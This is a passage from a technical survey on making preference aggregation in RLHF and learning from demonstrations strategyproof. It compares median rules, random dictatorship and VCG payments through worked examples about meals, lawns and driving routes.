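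With this change, the designer could get the same final lottery by asking people to write down a ranking. Demonstrations are more useful if people find it hard to rank actions they haven't tried, but they also take a lot of work. A full run requires N × M demonstrations to choose one final action, and each person has to carry out even her least favourite. If the actions are the 40-step trajectories from the grid experiments, there are about 10²⁴ to demonstrate, and the guaranteed bound on distortion is above a trillion.

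Even if everyone ranks three meals in the same order, the robot makes their shared favourite only 44% of the time. With 100 meals, that falls to about 10%. Random dictatorship would always choose their favourite, despite its worse distortion. Boutilier and colleagues describe the worst-case model as the least practical of the three they study.

The learner could do better if it knew how strongly people felt. Ebadian and colleagues cite a result showing that distortion can be reduced to a constant if the learner asks people for a few of their values as well as their rankings. The number of questions grows only as (log M)². But the guarantee depends on truthful answers, and Clara could say that she values pasta at 0 to make a compromise less likely.

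## Can an aggregation rule remove the gain from exaggeration without payments?

The three neighbours who share a lawn want the robot to water it for 2, 4 and 9 minutes, and under the averaging rule each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the robot instead waters for the median of the demonstrated times, which has as many times above it as below it. If everyone is honest, it waters for 4 minutes.

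The neighbour who wants 4 is satisfied. The neighbour who wants 9 would like more water, but the median stays at 4 whether he demonstrates 9 minutes or 90. He can change it only by demonstrating less than 4 minutes, which lowers it. Similarly, the neighbour who wants 2 can only raise it. The same argument works for any set of times, so honesty is a dominant strategy as long as preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes outcomes less the further they are from her ideal.

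The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody gains by lying under this rule even if the designer adds fixed votes of her own. For example, if people vote for 2, 4 and 9 minutes and the designer adds two votes for 5, the median is 5. Medians with fixed votes are the only strategyproof rules that depend just on people's ideals and treat everyone alike.

The median can leave the group worse off than the average of honest reports would. When discomfort is the squared gap, the median of 4 minutes causes a total discomfort of 29, compared with 26 for the honest average of 5. But if discomfort is proportional to the gap, the median minimizes the total, at 7 compared with 8 for the average.

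Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia brought the idea to machine learning in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (2010). A learner fits a function to numbers that people supply, and each person wants the function to match her own numbers. If the function is a constant, minimising squared errors gives the average, and minimising absolute errors gives the median. With absolute errors, people can't gain by misreporting if each supplies one number, but they may if they supply several. Suppose one person's numbers are 0, 0 and 10, and another's are 10 and 10. The median of all five is 10, so the first person's total error is 20. If she reports her 10 as a 0, the median becomes 0 and her total error, measured against her true numbers, falls to 10.

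Their solution is to fit each person's numbers separately, replace her numbers with that fit, and then fit everyone's together. In the example this gives 0, so the first person has no need to lie. The total error is 30, while the minimum is 20. For constant functions, they prove the total error is never more than three times the minimum.

### A median of estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues proceed in the same order for comparison labels, estimating each person's reward first and then taking a median. Each of k labellers compares n pairs of options, and rewards are weighted sums of d known features. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has four steps:

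1. For each labeller, find the reward weights that make her answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Form a confidence set around this estimate, wide enough that it very probably contains the weights she answered with.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's confidence set and take the median separately for each feature. Collect the medians from every possible way of picking.
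4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and deploy the policy with the highest score.

A confidence set is narrow where the labeller's comparisons were informative and wide elsewhere. If she never compares two options that differ in humour, her answers don't show how much she cares about humour.

Suppose humour is the only feature, and a chatbot's policy can set it anywhere from −1 (solemn) to 1 (joking). Three labellers give it weights of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. With unlimited data, the median is 0.1 and the learner sets humour to 1. Now suppose each estimate is correct but has a margin of error of 0.2 either way. The median could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. A joking chatbot might then score as low as −0.1 and a solemn one as low as −0.3, so the cautious choice is to set humour to 0.

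The second labeller can improve on this by exaggerating. If she answers as if her weight were 0.5, the median is at least 0.3, the learner sets humour to 1, and she gains 0.1. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof when data is limited. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeller i gains no more from misreporting than

c κ_i √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

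Here c is a constant, and κ_i measures how badly her comparisons cover the possible policies. It is large if some policy relies on features that her comparisons hardly test. It depends on every policy, not just the best one, because a lie could lead the learner to any of them. The designer picks the comparisons in advance, so the labeller can't affect κ_i. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

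The constant includes a factor of 2 + exp(−m) + exp(m), where m is the largest reward an option can have. The factor is about 5 when m is 1 and about 22,000 when m is 10. It is so large because someone with a very strong preference nearly always picks the same option, so it is hard to tell from her answers how strong the preference is. When labellers compare whole trajectories, m is the largest total reward over all the steps. With 40 steps worth up to 1 each, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the bound is useless in practice.

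A second guarantee concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, the average reward per person falls short of the best possible by at most

c √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) κ*

where κ* measures how badly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeller whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as labellers are added. The second allows for errors in the estimates, and grows with the number of labellers. Ignoring the logarithms, four times as many labellers would halve the first term, but to halve the second as well, each of them would have to make 64 times as many comparisons.

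This growth probably comes from the proof rather than the method. Kleine Buening and colleagues correct the estimates one labeller at a time and add up the k changes to the median. But if every labeller's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most some amount, the median is also off by at most that amount, however many labellers there are. A tighter bound should therefore exist, at least when every labeller's comparisons test every feature well.

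### When the median is a majority vote

Both guarantees also assume that the average feature values policies can achieve fill a box. With two features that each run from −1 to 1, each point of the square, including the corners, must be achievable by some policy. The best policy on a box sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so the size of a weight doesn't affect the choice.

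With unlimited data and an odd number of labellers, the median weight on a feature is positive exactly when most labellers put a positive weight on it. The method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature, which is what the two-step garden rule does. The 1/k welfare bound applies to neither, because some rankings of the outcomes are impossible when people's rewards add up over separate features.

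When the number of labellers is even, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle values, which lets a labeller gain by exaggerating. If two labellers have weights of 0.3 and −0.1, the average is 0.1, but the second labeller can make it negative by claiming a weight of −1. The designer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle values, or always the higher.

Without a box, labellers can manipulate the median even if the learner has unlimited data. This example uses the two options from the earlier labelling examples, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0). Three labellers have the weights below.

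| | Weights | Value of a | Value of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Labeller 3 | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Median, all honest | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median if labeller 1 claims (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With honest labels, the learner chooses *a*. Labeller 1 prefers *b*, and gets it by pretending not to care about the second feature. She gains 0.05, while the group's total falls from 1.80 to 1.65. On a box, this lie would gain her nothing, because the learner would never have to give up one feature to get another.

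In a decision process, increasing one feature nearly always limits another. If the features are the shares of time a robot spends in different areas, they have to add up to 1, so the robot cannot maximise two at once. A box with ten features has 1,024 corners, and each corner would need a policy that reaches it. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both guarantees to decision processes, but only by assuming that the features still fill a box when averaged over the states that a policy visits. Tasks that split into unrelated choices, like the garden, meet this condition. Driving across a city does not, because spending more time on the motorway leaves less for the coast road.

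### An intense minority

The welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as labellers are added. The proof assumes that labellers' weights are drawn independently from a distribution in which extreme values are rare, but the distribution's median and average also have to coincide, as they do if it is symmetrical.

Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of 10 on it. The average is 3.4, but the median becomes almost certain to be −1 as labellers are added. The proof requires that a labeller's weight is unlikely to be far below the average, and here 60% of the weights are 4.4 below it. If the feature runs from −1 to 1, the learner sets it to −1 and people get −3.4 on average, instead of the 3.4 they would get if it were set to 1.

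Using the median instead of the average does no harm on a box if both have the same sign for every feature. So the rule works well when majorities are usually right about what is best for the group, and badly when a minority cares much more than the majority.

This affects exaggeration too. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that labellers who exaggerate without reversing any preference cannot make the policy worse, because they only help the learner get the sign of the median right. In the humour example, the second labeller's exaggeration does raise the group's total from 0 to 0.3, but if the third labeller's weight were −3 instead of −0.3, it would lower the total from 0 to −2.4.

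A rule that ignores intensity protects the group from false claims of intensity. With a majority vote on each feature, the eleventh labeller's claim to care strongly about an irrelevant feature would count as only one vote.

### Voting on questions instead of features

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by having people vote on the questions a deployed model will face. Each question z offers two options, and α_z is the first option's features minus the second's. A model with weights θ picks the first option with probability σ(α_z · θ), where σ(x) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)). The model's impact is

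ψ(θ) = E_z [α_z (σ(α_z · θ) − 1/2)]

where E_z averages over the questions in deployment. The impact shows how much more of each feature people get from the model than they would get from tossing a coin on every question. If person n's weights are θ_n, her gain over coin-tossing is θ_n · ψ(θ). Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular questions differently.

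Always picking the first option on a question moves a model's impact in the direction of α_z, and always picking the second moves it the opposite way. Adding up these movements over all questions gives the set of possible impacts, a many-sided shape called a zonotope. If each question involved only one feature, the shape would be a box. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model can achieve any impact inside the shape, and that only one choice of weights produces each impact, apart from differences that no deployment question could reveal.

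They also describe strategyproof mechanisms in terms of menus, following Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg (1990). A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each person has a menu of outcomes that depends only on what the others report, and the mechanism always picks an outcome that is everyone's favourite from their own menu. In the lawn example, the median rule lets the neighbour who wants 2 minutes get anything from 4 to 9, depending on what she demonstrates. The one who wants 4 can get anything from 2 to 9, and the one who wants 9 can get anything from 2 to 4. Each neighbour's favourite time from their own menu is 4. Under the averaging rule, the neighbour who wants 4 minutes can get them only by lying.

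This test is exact, but it doesn't show how to construct a rule that passes. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all the strategyproof mechanisms for people who maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a short list of alternatives. A designer could instead train a rule on data and penalise it for the largest gain from lying that a search can find. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which comes from auction design. The search can miss the best lies, so a rule that seems to keep people honest in training can fail when someone finds a better lie.

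Voting by issues is a family of rules that generalises the garden's separate votes. For each question, the learner uses only which option each person prefers, and a fixed formula turns these votes into the probability of picking each option. An extra vote for an option never lowers its probability, and an option that everyone votes for is certain to be picked. Honest voting is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the garden, and nobody can exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly a person prefers an option.

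### Many people's wishes in one model

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It chooses each option with probability equal to that option's share of the votes, or its weighted share if the designer gives some people more votes. Drawing a new person for each question and answering as she would has the same effect, on average, as drawing one person for all the questions.

A designer could do this by training a separate model for every participant and switching between them at random, but Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model is enough. If 70% of people favour the first option on a question, a model picks it 70% of the time when α_z · θ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With thousands of questions and only a few features, no single θ may match the vote on every question. But one θ can match the overall impact, which gives each person the same average reward as the lottery would. (If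 everyone agrees on everything, the weights have to grow without limit, and the model only approaches the right impact.)

The vote shares must not depend on what people report, but people don't need to know them. Someone has to choose the shares, and under ordinary anonymous RLHF this is whoever recruits the labellers, who may not realise they are doing it.

The model also has to keep sampling its answers at random. If its operator later sets it to always give its most likely answer, each answer will depend on weights that reflect the votes on all the other questions. Someone might then gain by voting dishonestly on a question she cares little about.

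A designer can use the same framework to set a minimum level of welfare for every person and maximise total welfare subject to that minimum. The calculation gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. But this gives people a reason to appear badly off, as labellers have under MaxMin-RLHF, so the designer gives up strategyproofness to guarantee the minimum.

### What random dictatorship gives up

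A small example shows why the worst-case distortion of random dictatorship is unbounded here. Suppose ten flatmates have a robot that can open the windows and play music at breakfast. One of them values open windows at 10 and music at 8. The other nine lose 1 from each. The best policy is to open the windows and play no music, for a total of 10 − 9 = 1. But each flatmate, as dictator, would choose either both or neither. The robot therefore does both 10% of the time, and the expected total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0, the same as if it tossed a coin for each task. A majority vote on each task also gives 0, because the robot then does neither.

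The loss is less serious than the infinite ratio suggests. The ratio is infinite because the group had so little to gain. The flatmates miss out on a total of 1, while one of them alone has 18 at stake.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four datasets of human choices. They fitted a set of weights to each participant, calculated the policy with the highest total welfare, and compared it with a random dictatorship with equal chances for everyone. Losses are shares of the best possible gain over coin-tossing. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of each question.

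| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Two responses from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss grows as people disagree more. With a margin of 0.41, about 70% of people take the majority side on a typical question, so a random dictator overrules the majority about 30% of the time.

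The food rescue figure comes from only 19 participants. The Moral Machine figure may overstate the loss, because errors in the fitted weights look like disagreement between people. In a check on 200 Moral Machine participants, weights fitted to some of a person's choices predicted the rest correctly only 60% of the time, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate overall than calling every choice 50–50.

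The losses also depend on the scale the researchers use to compare people, which measures strength of feeling by consistency.

When people's choices were nearly free of noise, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than either ordinary RLHF or the policy with the highest total welfare. It still left some of the 2,387 people in the Community Alignment data worse off than coin-tossing would have.

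### From comparisons to demonstrations

The results for comparisons and reported preferences would be easy to apply to demonstrations if an honest demonstration revealed everything the rule needs. An honest demonstration gives a person the most reward while she performs it, so if honesty is a dominant strategy when demonstrations have no consequences of their own, it remains one for any demonstration weight β. The median rule for the lawn therefore works unchanged for neighbours who demonstrate with a hose.

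For most tasks, a demonstration reveals much less. Podimata separates research on people who alter their features from research on people who alter their labels, such as the regression work by Dekel and colleagues. A demonstrator does something like both, because she chooses which situations the learner sees as well as what she does in them. Unlike the labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, she can affect how well her data covers the possible policies.

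A demonstrator's honest demonstration may cover the features badly, as when she stays in the better of the two rewarding areas on the grid. Her confidence set is then wide for most features, and a cautious learner can't count on her support for them. She would do better to visit more of the grid. This teaches the learner and may well benefit the group, but it means that acting as if nobody were watching is no longer her best choice.

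Voting on each question also requires a list of questions. For demonstrations, the natural questions are what to do in each state, and a designer could place every demonstrator in the same set of states and record one action in each. This works if an action has no effect on later states. Otherwise, the outcome of one vote changes how much the other votes matter.

For example, suppose three drivers vote at every junction. Turning right leads to the hill road, which one driver values at 2. Turning left leads to a second junction, where the choice is between the coast road, which she values at 3, and a tunnel, which she values at 0. Alone, she would turn left and take the coast road. But if the other two are split on the first turn and both prefer the tunnel to the coast road, her honest vote to turn left sends the learner into the tunnel, so she should vote to turn right.

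A demonstrator can still gain by exaggerating if the learner instead takes the median of the demonstrators' feature counts. Suppose one driver demonstrates the motorway, one the hill road and one the coast road, and the features are the shares of the trip on each road. For every road, two drivers have a share of 0 and one has a share of 1, so the median is 0 for all three roads, which no route can match. The learner gets closest by taking each road a third of the time. The motorway driver from earlier, who values the three roads at 3, 2 and 0, then gets 5/3 on average. If she demonstrates the hill road instead, its median share becomes 1, the learner always takes it, and she gets 2. She gains 1/3 and loses β on her own trip, so lying benefits her whenever β is below 1/3.

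If the learner reproduced the average of the counts, the same lie would hurt her. Honesty again gives her 5/3, but demonstrating the hill road makes the learner take it two thirds of the time and the coast road the rest, which is worth only 4/3 to her. Averaging does better than the median here because her reward is a weighted sum of the features. Writing w_i for her true weights and f(τ_j) for the feature counts of person j's demonstration, her reward in deployment is

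w_i · (1/N) Σ_j f(τ_j) = (1/N) w_i · f(τ_i) + (1/N) Σ_{j≠i} w_i · f(τ_j)

She controls only the first term on the right, and her favourite trajectory maximises it whatever the others do, so honest demonstration is a dominant strategy for every β. A maximum-entropy learner that matches average feature counts is in effect a random dictatorship in a single model, much as RLHF is when labels are noise-free.

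This argument is consistent with the earlier examples in which demonstrators manipulate an average, because those examples break one of its conditions. The neighbours' rewards are not proportional to minutes, and Fickinger and colleagues' learner optimises the inferred reward instead of sampling from the behaviour it fitted. Optimising turns a small change in the inferred weights into a large change in the route, which can make a lie worthwhile. The argument also requires deployment to use the same map and starting points as the demonstrations, since matching feature counts on one map does not guarantee matching them on another.

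A designer who meets these conditions gets honest demonstrations without payments, but has to accept a learner that favors one demonstrator at a time instead of compromising between them. Clara and David's robot would make curry half the time and soup the other half, and would never make the pasta that gives them the highest total reward.

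## Can payments make honesty the best choice?

Clara and David could get their pasta if the designer asked each of them what every meal was worth and then charged them for their influence on the choice. Suppose curry is worth $0.60 to Clara, pasta $0.40 and soup nothing, while soup is worth $0.60 to David, pasta $0.40 and curry nothing. If both report honestly, the robot makes pasta, which has the highest total value at $0.80.

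Each of them then pays for the loss they impose on the other. If Clara weren't there, the robot would make soup, which is worth $0.60 to David. With her there, he gets pasta, which is worth $0.40 to him, so she pays the $0.20 difference. David pays $0.20 for the same reason, and each comes out $0.20 ahead.

Clara could force the robot to make curry by claiming that it is worth $1 to her. But David would then lose the whole $0.60, so she would have to pay $0.60. The curry is worth only $0.60 to her, so she would gain nothing overall.

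Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after the three people who developed it between 1961 and 1973. In general, the learner chooses the outcome x with the highest total reported value, and person i pays

max_y Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(y) − Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x)

where v̂_j is what person j reports. If v_i is her true value, subtracting the payment leaves her with

v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x) − max_y Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(y)

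She can't affect the last term, because it depends only on the others' reports. The first two terms add up to the group's total, counting her true values. If she reports honestly, the learner picks x to maximise this total, so she can't gain by lying, whatever the others report. If nobody's values are negative, an honest person never loses by taking part, because the best total with her is at least as high as the best total without her.

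### Lying together

The guarantee covers only people who lie alone. Suppose Clara and David both claim that pasta is worth $1 and the other meals nothing. The robot still makes pasta. But David now seems to want pasta anyway, so Clara's presence doesn't appear to make him worse off, and she pays nothing. David pays nothing for the same reason, and each keeps $0.40 instead of $0.20. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, because each person's lie lowers only the other's bill.

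That lie hurts only whoever collects the payments, but other lies do more damage. Suppose Clara's sister Emma moves in. She values curry at $0.60 and the other meals at nothing, and David now values soup at $2. Soup should win, by $2 to $1.20. If Clara alone claimed to value curry at $10, she would get it but pay $1.40, more than it is worth to her. If both sisters claim $10, curry wins and neither pays anything, because either sister's claim would have beaten David's on its own. One person with two accounts could do the same, which is a serious problem for a learner that gathers its data online.

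### Charging for a whole policy

In sequential decisions, a policy takes the place of the meal. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, describe a version for Markov decision processes. Everyone reports a reward function, the learner finds the policy π with the highest expected total, and person i pays

p_i = V*(R̂_-i) − V^π(R̂_-i)

Here R̂_-i is the sum of the others' reported reward functions, V^π(R̂_-i) is the reward they can expect from policy π, and V*(R̂_-i) is the most they could expect from any policy. The others can include the designer, whose reward may be negative if the policy costs money to run.

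The proof is nearly the same as before. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so person i's expected reward minus her payment is V^π(R_i + R̂_-i) − V*(R̂_-i). She can't affect the second term, and an honest report makes the learner choose the policy that maximises the first.

The drivers who voted at each junction show what this adds. Suppose their values are as follows.

| | Hill road | Coast road | Tunnel |
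| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Driver 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Driver 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Driver 1 no longer has to guess how the second vote will go, because she reports her values and the learner does the planning. The learner chooses the hill road, and she gains 1 after paying 1. If she lied to get the coast road, she would gain nothing, because she would pay 3 for a road worth 3 to her.

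The learner has more to find out than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because Driver 1's bill depends on what the other two would get from the tunnel, a route the learner never takes. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) have the learner first explore widely, without regard to reward, so that it can later evaluate policies it will never run. The learner's regret then grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(1/2) in ordinary reinforcement learning, and they prove that no algorithm has a better exponent. Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

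*Pessimism meets VCG* studies a learner that can't explore and has only K recorded trajectories, along with the rewards that people reported at each step. If the data covers every policy well, the bound on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks as K^(-1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Going by the paper's formula and ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of steps in the task would require 256 times as many trajectories to keep the same bound.

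The designer also has to decide who pays for the learner's uncertainty. If she uses a low estimate of the first term of the price and a high estimate of the second, people's bills are small and she bears the cost of any error. Lyu, Wang and colleagues recommend this for public goods, and expect a profit-seeking company to do the opposite.

### Payments for labels

People rarely know their whole reward function, so several researchers have built payment rules around simpler reports. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each labeller gives every possible answer to a question a probability that shows how much she likes it. The learner combines these reports into a single set of probabilities, and a labeller is worse off the further that set is from her own view.

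Without charges, a labeller can gain by exaggerating. In the paper's example, one labeller favours the first of two answers by 0.6 to 0.4, and all the others favour the second by 0.8 to 0.2. One pooling rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone labeller instead reports about 0.87 for the first answer, it gets 0.6, which is her true preference.

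Park and colleagues pool the reports to minimise the total distance from everyone's view, and charge each labeller for the extra distance she causes the others. The neighbours with the lawn fit this model, since their discomfort is the squared distance from their ideal. With ideals of 2, 4 and 9 minutes, the average of 5 minutes minimises total discomfort. The neighbour who wants 4 would pay 0.5, because the other two have a total discomfort of 25 at 5 minutes and would have had 24.5 without her. If she reports 1 minute to bring the average down to 4, she saves 1 in discomfort but her payment rises to 4.5, so payments can make honesty the best choice even when reports are averaged.

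Park and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. Their proof needs no allowance for estimation error because labellers report exactly the numbers that the rule uses. But the theorem covers only the pooled probabilities. A developer still has to train a model on them, and labellers who care about how the model behaves might gain from errors in that training.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask people only to compare pairs of options. A planner estimates their costs from the answers and applies VCG to the estimates. The application is an electricity grid that needs households to cut their heating or cooling at busy times. The planner pays the households because it is asking them to bear costs.

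Suppose two households have to cut 2 kilowatt-hours between them, and a cut of a kilowatt-hours causes a household a² dollars of discomfort. The cheapest plan is for each to cut 1. Without the first household, the second would have to make the whole cut, at a cost of $4 instead of $1. The first household has saved it $3, so that is what the planner pays, leaving the household $2 ahead. (The paper's formula, as printed, compares the plan with the others' cheapest plan overall, even if household 1 then makes the whole cut. That would charge the household $1, and the paper's guarantee that honest people don't lose by taking part would fail. The comparison has to be with plans that leave the household out.)

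Landolt and colleagues prove that after K comparisons per person, with high probability, anyone who lies can gain at most an amount that shrinks as K^(-1/2), the same rate as for Kleine Buening and colleagues' median. If the planner alternates between asking questions and carrying out plans, the total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average gain per round goes to zero. Households get a fixed fee in the question rounds, so lying in those rounds gains them nothing directly.

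In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 when the planner paid people their estimated costs. Under VCG, the largest gain from any of the four lies tested was 0.03. Each of these lies shifted the household's parameters by a fixed amount, but a real household could lie in many other ways.

The proof also relies on assumptions that a designer could easily violate. Costs must be linear in known features, answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the planner must know how consistently each person chooses. The planner must also estimate each person's costs from her own answers alone, because she could change her own payment if her answers affected the estimates of her neighbours' costs. Developers like to pool data because they then need fewer labels. Park and colleagues do this elsewhere in their paper, where they learn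 features of the reward from everyone's comparisons together. VCG payments based on such estimates would lose their guarantee.

### When the learner can't find the best option

The VCG proof assumes that the learner finds the best outcome for the reported values. Suppose the kitchen robot saves time by considering only meals that are somebody's favourite. With honest reports, it compares curry and soup, and Clara gains nothing from either. She pays $0.60 for curry, which is all it is worth to her, or gets soup free, which is worth nothing to her. If she instead claims that pasta is worth $0.70 to her, it becomes her reported favourite, so the robot considers it, makes it, and charges her $0.20. She gains $0.20 by lying because the lie leads the robot to a better meal that it would otherwise have skipped.

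Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) face this problem on a much larger scale in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. Several advertisers want to influence a chatbot's reply to a user, and each reports a reward for any possible reply. The platform wants to maximize the total reward minus a penalty for straying from what its ordinary model would have written. Finding the best reply exactly is intractable, so the researchers reject VCG.

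In the MOSAIC mechanism, a language model writes M candidate replies and the advertisers report a reward for each. The platform picks one at random, favouring replies that have a high total reward and replies that its ordinary model is likely to produce. As M grows, the distribution of chosen replies approaches the best possible one, with an error that shrinks as 1/√M. The payments come from a 1987 result by the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, and they make honest reporting a dominant strategy even when M is small.

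This works because the platform's formula gives the exact best compromise among the replies on its shortlist, so the VCG argument applies to that shortlist even though the platform may have missed better replies. The kitchen robot could do the same by fixing its shortlist before anyone reports. Clara would have no reason to lie, but if pasta weren't on the list, nobody would get it. A poor search lowers welfare without giving anyone a reason to lie, provided that reports can't change the shortlist. The faster version of MOSAIC comes close to breaking this condition because it shows the language model a short description that each advertiser writes about itself. Soumalias and colleagues say that these descriptions should be accurate and easy to check.

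An advertiser may also sometimes pay more than the reply was worth to her. In their experiments, advertisers still gained on average.

Not much work has looked at payments over many rounds of training. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) criticise payment schemes for language models for this omission. One of these schemes, by Sun and colleagues (2024), uses payments to keep people honest when a developer fine-tunes a model with several reward models. Hao and Duan's own mechanism uses no payments, but it solves a different problem.

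### Rewarding accuracy

In Hao and Duan's model, part of which they published at a conference in 2025, workers answer questions such as whether a road is congested. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform takes a weighted average. Later it learns the truth, for example from sensors in the road, and gives more weight to workers who were accurate. The workers want influence or pay, and reporting honestly is the best way to get either. Hao and Duan prove that the platform's total regret grows only as √T over T rounds. If the platform used the median of the reports instead, regret could grow in proportion to T.

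A rule like this can encourage honesty. Suppose a worker's penalty is the squared gap between her report and the outcome, which is 1 if the road is congested and 0 if it is clear. If she believes congestion is 70% likely, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1.

But no sensor can check whether Clara likes curry. When the truth is unavailable, peer prediction methods score a person's answer by how it compares with other people's. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and gives higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It can be used for opinions and tastes as well as facts.

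These methods are good at getting people to think carefully and answer honestly, but they assume that people care about their score and not about what the learner does with the answers. If an honest answer earns a labeller five cents and a lie makes the deployed policy worth a dollar more to her, she will lie. The designer could raise the payments until honesty is the better choice, which would have much the same effect as a higher demonstration weight. But if all the members of a faction tell the same lie, they can make it look like a common opinion and may earn good scores for it. VCG avoids the need for high scores by charging each person according to her effect on the decision.

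### Payments based on demonstrations

Applying VCG to demonstrations means charging people based on inferred rewards, and a bad inference can make honesty expensive. Suppose the learner watches Clara make curry and David make soup, and infers that each values their own meal at $1 and everything else at nothing. The totals tie, and the robot makes curry because it comes first alphabetically. Clara pays $1 for a meal worth $0.60 to her. If she had made soup, the learner would have concluded that both of them wanted soup, and she would have paid nothing. Making soup avoids a net loss of $0.40 but means giving up a meal worth $0.60 during the demonstration, so she is better off misleading the learner if the demonstration weight β is below 2/3.

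More accurate inference fixes this. Suppose that after an honest demonstration, the learner's estimate of how much the demonstrator prefers any policy to any other is off by at most ε dollars. Then she can gain at most ε by misleading the learner, by the same argument that Landolt and colleagues use for comparisons. Misleading the learner also costs her β times the reward she gives up in the demonstration, so honesty is her best choice if this cost is always more than ε.

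Payments therefore work well when misleading demonstrations also reduce the demonstrator's reward. In a one-step task where rewards run from 0 to 1 and any misleading demonstration loses the demonstrator at least 0.1, Fickinger and colleagues' bound for arbitrary rules requires β to be above 10. With VCG payments and an ε of 0.01, β only has to be above 0.1. At a β of 0.001, ε would have to be below 0.0001.

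Ordinary demonstrations can't give that accuracy, however many the learner sees, because they don't show the scale of a person's reward, which VCG needs in dollars. The designer could measure it by offering people money to change their behaviour. If a driver agrees to take the hill road instead of the motorway for $4 but not for $3, her preference for the motorway is worth between $3 and $4. Landolt and colleagues could do something similar with comparisons, but their scheme always attaches the same payment to both options in a question. An offer that might really be carried out also discourages lying, since a driver who exaggerates her preference for the motorway has to turn down money she would have liked to take.

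### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Clara and David would be better off tossing a coin than using VCG, unless they get something for their payments. A coin toss between curry and soup is worth $0.30 to each of them on average, and VCG leaves them with $0.20 each. Pasta is worth more to the pair than either alternative, but they lose half of its value in payments.

If the designer refunds the payments by splitting the total equally between Clara and David, Clara again has a reason to exaggerate. She could claim that curry is worth $0.75. The robot would still make pasta and her own bill would still be $0.20, but David's would rise to $0.35, which would raise her share of the refund from $0.20 to about $0.28. To keep honesty dominant, the designer has to give the money to someone outside the group or return it in amounts that the recipients can't influence.

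When people provide a service, the designer has the opposite problem. The grid operator in the example pays the two households $6 in all for cuts that cost them $2. Landolt and colleagues list the failure to balance the budget among the known weaknesses of VCG. Lyu, Meng and colleagues cite a mechanism by Athey and Segal (2013) for sequential decisions that is efficient and balances its budget, if the designer accepts the weaker condition that honesty is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

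Unequal wealth is a more basic objection, because VCG measures what people want by what they are willing to pay. Suppose Clara is much richer than David, so a dollar matters a tenth as much to her. She cares no more about dinner than before, but her honest values are now $6, $4 and nothing. Curry wins, she pays $0.60, and David gets a meal he doesn't want. Rules without payments, such as medians and votes, don't have this problem.

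The designer could give everyone the same number of tokens to use instead of money. But the proof assumes that people value whatever they don't spend. If leftover tokens are worthless, Clara should bid all of hers on curry, however mild her preference. Tokens she could save for later decisions would have some value, but how much would depend on those decisions and on how other people bid.

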